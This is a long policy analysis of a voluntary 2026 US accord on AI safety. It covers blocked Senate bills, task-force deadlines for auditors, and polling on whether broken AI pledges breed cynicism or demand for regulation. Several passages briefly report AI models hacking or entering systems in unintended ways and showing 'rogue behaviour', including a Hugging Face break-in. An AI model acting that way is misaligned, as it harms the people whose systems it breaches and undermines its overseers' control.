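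The companies face no penalty if they break that commitment. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that he predicted the companies would be "policing each other". Rivals have some reason to expose each other's lapses, but all the signatories had an interest in keeping the terms easy. Existing law could still have a limited effect, because a state could sue a company for deception if it falsely announced that it had kept the accord, much as California has sued OpenAI.

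The signatories also wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". This was weaker than the White House's position three years earlier, in 2023, when it described that year's pledge as a first step towards binding obligations.

### What the accord added to the 2023 pledge

All six companies except xAI had signed the 2023 commitments. Amazon and Microsoft, two of the original signatories, have not signed the accord. CP24's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) notes that companies were already taking some of the steps or had already promised them.

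| 2023 commitment | 2026 accord |
|---|---|
| Red-teaming by insiders and outsiders before release | Monitoring during training and use, with an outside audit of the controls |
| Share information about risks | Regular meetings to update safety standards |
| Guard model weights | Not repeated |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | Not repeated |
| Make AI-generated pictures and sound recognisable | Not repeated |
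| Publish each model's abilities and limits | Not repeated; auditors report to a board committee |
| Research social harms; use AI on problems such as cancer | Not repeated |
| Nothing specific | Prevent models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways |
| Nothing comparable | An internal team to check the controls, and a board committee to oversee them |

The accord mainly adds the layers of checking and the promise about hacking. Mascellino connects that promise to the incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed. The accord also covers training, which matters because some of the worst incidents of 2026 happened before the companies released the models.

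The main loss is public reporting. Under the 2023 pledge, Wang and colleagues could at least score companies on what they published. A company could keep the 2026 accord without telling the public anything its auditor found. The accord's omissions don't necessarily release companies from their earlier promises, which they meant to last until regulation replaced them, but officials now monitor a different, shorter list of commitments.

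The accord does nothing about late safety reports or rewritten frameworks, which suggests that the incidents prompted it more than broken pledges did. It scores 1.

### How one senator can stop a bill

Two senators tried to pass binding rules that same month. The AI Emergency Button Act, a bill from John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, would have required AI companies to build an emergency shut-off for superintelligent models. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it on 16 September (Touchberry, 2026, *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*). Paul argued that Congress could kill innovation if it acted before it understood the technology (Anadolu Ajansı, 2026, *ABD Senatosunda "yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu" yasa tasarısının oylanması talebi engellendi*).

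On 29 September, the day Trump and the executives signed the accord, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, next tried to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would give the government access to advanced models 45 days before release. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026).

A single objection was enough to block passage because both sponsors had asked for unanimous consent. The Senate normally takes up a bill only when its majority leader makes time for it, and opponents can prolong the debate until 60 of the 100 senators vote to end it. Unanimous consent skips these steps and passes the bill immediately. If any senator objects, the request fails and the bill returns to the normal process.

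So neither bill lost a vote. A single objection blocks a request for unanimous consent even if the other 99 senators support the bill, so the objections are weak evidence of how many senators want regulation. Sponsors sometimes make such requests expecting an objection, because it puts an opponent on record. Senate leaders could have scheduled an ordinary debate on either bill but did not, which is better evidence of weak support than Paul's or Cruz's objection.

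The slower route was not working either. In mid-September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators had drafted a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, was negotiating a safety bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that their talks were at a standstill and the committee would not act before the November election. Cruz may have objected to Warner's bill partly to stop it from overtaking his own negotiations.

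In the House, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had already circulated a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act, which *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) mentions among the federal proposals of June. Congress therefore had plenty of proposals to work from, as it did after Enron.

### Dates for the promises

The accord at first had no deadlines. Trump assigned the follow-up to the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The group adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology. That period ends on about 12 February 2027.

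*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group commissioned a study of AI risks from the president's science advisers and planned a system for companies to report hacks and other incidents. Its leaders warned companies that "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action" would "not be tolerated". But they discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting, and it's unclear what they could do to a company that reported late.

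On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on deadlines, which remain voluntary. SpaceX took part in place of xAI, which it now owns. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines.

| Deadline | Promise | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the company says it has one, but not whether the team has any power |
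| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name, if either side discloses it |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for safety controls | The announcement itself |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | The standards, if the company publishes them |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | Whether it met, if the company says so |

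The roadmap is the easiest promise to check, because the company has to announce it. The auditor is the next easiest, because a company that wants credit for hiring one will probably name it, and a refusal would at least be noticeable. The board meeting is the weakest promise. In the White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, companies "will aim" to have the committee meet, so a company that misses the date can say that it tried.

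The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could hire one by December 31, give it little access and wait a year for a report without missing a deadline. The dates are still an improvement on September, when companies had no deadlines to meet. The Seoul commitments also had a deadline, but governments did nothing to the companies that missed it. This time there are only six companies to check, and officials have been meeting them in person.

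### Arguments for and against the accord

Speed is the best argument for the accord. The companies agreed on steps with set dates about nine weeks after signing, while S.B. 53 took effect nearly two years after Wiener's first bill. If every company hires a competent auditor in December, people will be safer in January than if they had waited for the Senate to act.

Supporters also value the accord's flexibility. The companies agreed to meet regularly and update their standards as models improve, which is easier than amending a law. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press, in a report published by CP24, that the accord balanced regulation with the freedom needed to innovate, including on safety. But the companies could also relax the standards, as several have already done with their own frameworks.

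The argument from competition with China is that strict rules would slow American developers but not Chinese ones. It is stronger against a ban on releasing some models than against the four layers, because the signatories say they will adopt those layers anyway. If they do, a law requiring the same steps should slow them very little. It would add some burdens, such as legal advice and fixed definitions that might soon be out of date. Its main other effect, stopping companies from doing less than they promised, is hard to present as a disadvantage.

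Critics quoted by CP24 doubted the accord's enforcement and wording. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned relying so heavily on self-policing after the hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies would reduce the risks. These criticisms are mostly right about the accord as a long-term arrangement, but they are weaker as reasons not to sign it, since nobody had a law ready to pass that week.

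### Amodei's proposal and Sacks's reply

The signatories disagreed with some of Trump's advisers about what should come next. Basu reported that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" thanks to Trump's leadership. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026), Amodei had also said at the White House that "we can win safely", so he was not asking the government to give up on competition.

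Amodei's November essay, which announced Anthropic's training delay, also described the law he wanted. Developers would have to assess their models' risks, let outsiders test the models and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. The government could block a risky training run. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The power to block training would put this proposal at step 4, well beyond anything in the accord.

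Axios reported in December that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", which usually means that an industry has shaped regulation to benefit itself. The charge is partly fair for the assessments and evaluators, because Anthropic already does much of this work and can afford the rest, whereas a smaller rival might struggle. Legislators could reduce that problem by exempting smaller companies, as California did.

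The charge is less convincing against the waiting period, because the company with the strongest model would have to wait first, while rivals could use the time to catch up. Amodei might still gain if he expected OpenAI or Google to be ahead, but no one can be sure of that when writing a law that lasts for years. Sacks's objection applies at least as strongly to the accord, which he welcomed. Zuckerberg told reporters that the company leaders had drafted its principles themselves.

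### Forestalling law or preparing it

The accord did not cause the Senate's failures in September. Paul blocked Kennedy's bill two weeks before the accord was signed, and Everett and Gold reported that talks had stalled hours before the signing. If the accord forestalls a law later, it will do so by giving senators who are unsure about regulation a reason to wait.

So far the new pledge looks more like a substitute for a law than preparation for one. Trump said that companies should police themselves, his officials left new rules off the agenda in October, and his administration has spent a year trying to remove state laws. But if Sacks was right when he warned in May that voluntary review tends to become compulsory, Congress could easily require the audits that the companies already pay for. The codification clause also gives a future administration a text signed by six companies to cite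 in favour of a law.

The next few months should provide better evidence. The accord is forestalling law if senators cite it as a reason to vote against a bill, or if the signatories lobby against making their own four layers legal duties. It is preparing the way for law if the task force publishes which companies met their deadlines and recommends compulsory rules for those that didn't. Such a recommendation would be the strongest evidence if it came from officials who had preferred self-policing, as Newsom's reversal on the kill switch did in California.

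Congress could turn the pledge into law and still leave some developers with weaker rules than before, because a federal law could require the four layers and also override the states. Companies would then face a compulsory audit everywhere, but California could lose its incident reports and the power to adopt the stricter measures its officials proposed in November.

The task force has not said what will happen to a company that misses a deadline. Clayton has deadlines, as Maas did in Germany, but he has not threatened a law. If a company has no auditor on 1 January, his task force will have about six weeks left to recommend something stronger.

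## Whether broken pledges breed cynicism or demand for law

A broken promise could make voters distrust AI companies, which would give them a reason to want regulation. It could also make them cynical, which is easy to confuse with distrust. Cynics think a law wouldn't help either, so they have a reason not to push for one. Officials will find it easier to do nothing when a company misses one of the accord's deadlines if voters already expect nothing from them.

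A survey that asks only whether people trust AI companies can't separate cynicism from demand for law, because people with either attitude will answer no. A third attitude is the resignation described earlier, in which a person wants a law but thinks the chance of winning one is too low to join a campaign. Telling these attitudes apart takes at least four questions.

| Attitude | Trusts AI companies? | Thinks a law would help? | Wants a law? | Expects to get one? |
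|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust | No | Yes | Yes | Possibly |
| Resignation | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cynicism | No | No | Weakly or not at all | Hardly matters |

Pollsters often ask how confident people are that the government can regulate AI. The answers are hard to interpret because people who lack confidence may think officials are incompetent, too close to the industry, or unwilling to act. Only some of these people would think a law pointless.

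### Distrust and the demand for government

People who distrust both business and the state often still want more government. Aghion, Algan and colleagues compared survey answers with regulation in up to 57 countries in *Regulation and Distrust* (2010). In countries where more people thought you can't be too careful in dealing with others, entrepreneurs had to complete more steps to open a business legally. Distrust accounted for about a third of the variation in the number of steps. They propose that people who expect entrepreneurs to pollute or cheat prefer regulation by corrupt officials to no regulation.

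They also looked at individual responses to the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey in which people placed themselves on a ten-point scale between "people should provide for themselves" and "the government should take more responsibility". Those who distrusted major companies were 0.198 points closer to the government end than otherwise similar people in the same country. Distrust of civil servants made almost no difference, at 0.026 points with a standard error of 0.040. The data make a shift of more than about 0.05 points away from the government end unlikely, whereas a clear shift in that direction would be expected if distrust of officials made people give up on government.

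Between 1990 and 2000, distrust of civil servants rose by 12.5 percentage points more in former socialist countries than in the rich democracies used for comparison. Support for state ownership of business also rose more there, although that difference was significant only at the 10 percent level. People there seem to have trusted officials less while wanting more from the state.

This gives the learning hypothesis some support, but it applies only loosely to AI pledges. The effects are small, and the question about responsibility concerns welfare more than safety standards. Aghion and colleagues studied general attitudes that people learn in their families, whereas a broken pledge is a single piece of news. They consider their evidence on demand consistent with distrust causing regulation, but not proof of it.

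### How people react to hypocrisy

Experiments on corporate hypocrisy more closely resemble a broken pledge, because the company claims to behave well and doesn't. *Corporate Social Hypocrisy and Firm Sales* (2019) reports two experiments and ten years of data on 3,308 firms, and concludes that consumers buy less from hypocritical companies. Institute for PR's *The joint effect of corporate social irresponsibility and social responsibility* summarises two experiments by Cen April Yue and colleagues, with 361 and 291 American adults. People reacted worse when a company did good and bad things at once than when the good deeds followed the bad ones. If people react to AI companies the same way, a new pledge may calm them more after an incident than during it.

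Demasi and Voegtlin (2022), in *When the private and the public self don't align*, found that some people, depending on how they saw their own morality, felt less anger at a company's inconsistency and were less willing to try to change its behaviour. An average reaction can therefore hide a group that reacts less strongly.

These studies mostly measure what people do as customers. A shopper can punish a hypocritical company without wanting a law, and many people have no AI product to give up. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) found that 51 percent of American adults did not use chatbots in February 2026.

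The Swiss greenwashing experiment measured demand for a law, and on average the accusation hardly changed it. However, voters who read the accusation against car importers rated their support for compulsory reporting 0.27 points higher, on a seven-point scale, than those who read only about the importers' promises. Kolcava found no significant effect for supermarkets, perhaps because shoppers can avoid plastic themselves. People can't avoid a rogue AI agent through their own purchases, so news of a broken AI pledge might raise demand for a law more than the Swiss average implies. This is a guess based on one result among several comparisons, and even the effect for car importers was modest.

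### Does the tenth broken promise matter?

*Scandal-ridden campaigns* describes an experiment that followed a fictitious congressional campaign on social media and varied how much scandal the candidate faced. Mandi Bates Bailey, who discussed this research in the Niskanen Center's *Why scandals don't add up to damage candidates* (2023), found that several scandals hurt a candidate no more than one. The proposed reason is that voters can take in only so much information.

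That result isn't evidence of cynicism. The extra scandals didn't add to the damage, but they didn't make voters forgive the candidate either. By analogy, a tenth missed deadline might do little to increase distrust of AI companies, but it wouldn't restore their reputation. Repeated breaches could still be a problem for campaigners, who would get less attention for each new one.

Party loyalty also protects politicians. *Do Scandals Matter?*, which covers American scandals from 1972 to 2021, reports that politicians generally survived more often in the polarised era, although White House officials under Trump did not survive more often than in the past. AI companies have no comparable group of loyal voters. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes an October 2026 poll in which few Americans thought either party had an advantage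 in handling AI. AI companies could gain this protection if one party made AI safety its cause and the other sided with the industry.

### What Americans say about AI companies and rules

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 74 percent of American adults had little or no trust in the people who run AI companies, and 86 percent supported requiring the companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that the pollsters interviewed 1,202 people from 24 to 27 September, so they finished two days before the White House accord.

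Those two figures limit how common cynicism can be. At least 60 percent of adults (74 + 86 − 100) both distrust the companies' leaders and want compulsory standards. At most 14 percent could distrust the leaders without supporting compulsory standards, because 9 percent opposed the standards and about 5 percent gave no opinion.

Confidence in the government is much lower than support for rules. Pew Research Center found that in February 2026, 67 percent of adults had little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI effectively, and 59 percent had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly. The question about companies is the closest measure in these polls of whether people trust companies to police themselves. Depending on how much the two groups overlap, between 26 and 59 percent of adults had little or no confidence in either. This group probably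 includes any cynics, but also many people who want a law.

Two other pollsters have tracked the demand for regulation. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked whether the government was doing enough to regulate AI. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked mostly the same people a similar question twice, about four months apart.

| Answer | Earlier | Later | Some events in between |
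|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no confidence in companies (Pew Research Center) | 59%, August 2024 | 59%, February 2026 | Companies miss the Seoul deadline; Google drops its weapons pledge |
| Little or no confidence in government to regulate (Pew Research Center) | 62%, August 2024 | 67%, February 2026 | The same, and Trump revokes Biden's order |
| Government is not doing enough (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 69%, April 2025 | 74%, March 2026 | xAI misses its own deadline; Anthropic drops its pause commitment |
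| Government has done too little (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 65%, February–March 2026 | 68%, June–July 2026 | Anthropic's Mythos model alarms officials; Trump keeps testing voluntary |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 55%, March 2026 | 53%, September 2026 | The Hugging Face break-in and other agent incidents |

Demand for regulation held steady or rose only slightly in both series that measured it, and the increase from 65 to 68 percent could easily be chance. Distrust of companies did not change during a year and a half of missed deadlines and rewritten policies. The clearest loss of confidence was in the government, with the share answering "none" rising from 21 to 26 percent.

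### Why the trends don't show cause

Some surveys were poorly timed for measuring public reaction. Pew Research Center finished its interviews the day before Anthropic's new policy, which dropped the pause commitment, took effect. Annenberg Public Policy Center was in the middle of its first round when the policy took effect, and it finished its second on 19 July, two days before OpenAI disclosed the break-in. The second round would be a good baseline if the centre questions the same people again.

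Even where demand for regulation rose after companies broke their pledges, other things were changing too. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56 to 70 percent in the Quinnipiac University Poll series. That increase is nearly three times the rise in demand for regulation, which job fears could explain entirely. Most people may never have heard of the Seoul commitments. The whole country also got the same news at about the same time, so there is no unaffected group to show how opinion would have moved without the breaches.

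Party politics is a more obvious explanation for the fall in confidence in government. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI. The presidency had passed from a Democrat to a Republican between the 2024 and 2026 surveys. The Next Web (2026) instead suggested that the public had noticed Washington's failure to produce a coherent framework, including a scrapped executive order. If that is the order Trump declined to sign in May 2026, it can't explain answers people gave in February. Not every pollster found a decline. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 63 percent of voters lacked faith in the government's ability to regulate AI, a share that had been largely stable since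 2023.

### Campaigners and lawmakers

Campaigners have responded as the learning hypothesis predicts. On 16 September 2026, ARI (2026) and nineteen other organisations wrote to the Senate's leaders that AI companies had "broken the public trust time and again". They asked for binding government standards, compulsory independent audits, and a federal law that left states free to go further. The signatories included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies.

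However, most of the letter's reasons for distrusting companies had little to do with pledges. The signatories cited products that endanger users, incomplete disclosure of incidents, and whistleblowers' accounts. They did complain that neither the public nor lawmakers could tell whether companies were following "even their own commitments", but they also called the voluntary agreements progress. Many of these groups had wanted a law for years, so the letter shows how campaigners use failures to press for one, but not that the failures changed anyone's mind.

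ARI's president made a related argument the next day in *The people building the most powerful AI* (Carson, 2026). Carson pointed out that OpenAI had decided whether outside investigators could examine the Hugging Face break-in, and had set their timeline and limits. Carson welcomed new promises of access for evaluators, but asked whether oversight of such powerful systems should depend on promises at all. Campaigners can therefore use kept pledges, as well as broken ones, to argue for law.

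Legislators have mostly responded to danger rather than to broken pledges. *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 25 November 2026) collects reactions to an Axios report that employees at OpenAI and Anthropic increasingly feared their most powerful models could not be released safely. Senator Mark Kelly wanted independent examiners inside the companies, Senator Bernie Sanders wanted a halt to advanced AI development, and Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to leave the matter until next year. None of them mentioned a broken pledge in the statements Mills quotes. Senator Chris Van Hollen also said that Congress must step up. The four senators, three Democrats and an independent, were in the Senate minority, so they could demand action without having to deliver it.

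Senator Josh Hawley's response is more telling because he is a Republican, and Trump prefers to let companies police themselves. Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI's handling of the break-in and called the company "reckless" for continuing its tests after detecting rogue behaviour, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). But he was already a critic of large technology companies, and was also reacting to an incident.

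### Employees and rivals

Employees who see their company break a promise can speak out, leave or fall silent, and outsiders notice the first two. Carson writes that a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic resigned in September 2026 with a public warning. That autumn, more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies talked to Axios. According to Mills, some thought the problem of controlling the most advanced models could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new ones.

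Those employees evidently still thought that speaking could achieve something. But they were worried about what the models might do, and it isn't clear that broken promises moved many of them to speak. The number who speak can also rise while most of their colleagues go quiet, which is more likely now that OpenAI has dismissed three safety researchers in October. And each time a critic resigns, the remaining staff are less likely to object next time. Only an anonymous survey, taken before and after a broken promise, could show how many people had given up.

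Rival companies may also learn to expect less of each other. A company that keeps a costly promise after a competitor has broken the same one is at a disadvantage in the market, and it may lose some political protection too. Malhotra and colleagues found that a pledge forestalls a law best when nearly every company takes part, so one prominent defector could make the others' restraint less useful and give them another reason to abandon the pledge.

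OpenAI and Anthropic both planned for this possibility, with clauses that let them relax their safeguards if a rival did so. Yet in September 2026, after all those reversals, Sam Altman publicly agreed with Dario Amodei's call for a slower pace. Carson recounts that both then promised independent evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. They would have had little reason to match each other's promises if neither believed the other would keep any, unless they were really addressing Congress. Public statements can't settle what executives privately expect of their competitors, but documents from a lawsuit might reveal it.

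### How far the evidence supports cynicism

Some evidence could support the view that broken pledges breed cynicism. A quarter of Americans have no confidence at all in the government to regulate AI. Swiss voters who lost faith in companies' promises were not much more in favor of a law. Support for regulation in American polls has also coincided with years of inaction in Congress, which suggests that many supporters do little about it.

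In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey, opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49 to 61 percent between the two rounds, while demand for regulation hardly changed. Residents can sometimes stop a local building project, so perhaps opposition grows where people think it can succeed. Worry about electricity bills is at least as likely an explanation.

The evidence of demand for law is stronger. Neither series on the demand for regulation fell, and at least six in ten Americans distrust AI leaders and want compulsory standards. Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI, but 80 percent of Democrats told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the government had done too little, compared with 58 percent of Republicans. Most of these Democrats apparently doubted the officials in charge rather than regulation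 itself. Stephanie Stewart, a teacher in Utah, was critical of the government because she wanted it to do more. She complained to Ortutay and Sanders that it was going to let companies "do whatever they want".

Most Americans in 2026 therefore aren't cynical in the strict sense of no longer wanting a law. Resignation is harder to rule out, because these polls didn't measure whether people expected a law to pass or had done anything to help pass one.

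No study appears to have tested how people respond to an actual broken AI pledge. Researchers could do this by randomly assigning participants to read about zero, one or five breaches. They would then ask whether participants wanted a law, thought it would work and expected it to pass, and offer everyone the chance to write to their representative. Participants who read about five breaches would be resigned if they wanted a law as much as the others did but wrote fewer letters, and cynical if they wrote fewer letters and also wanted the law less because they thought it wouldn't work.
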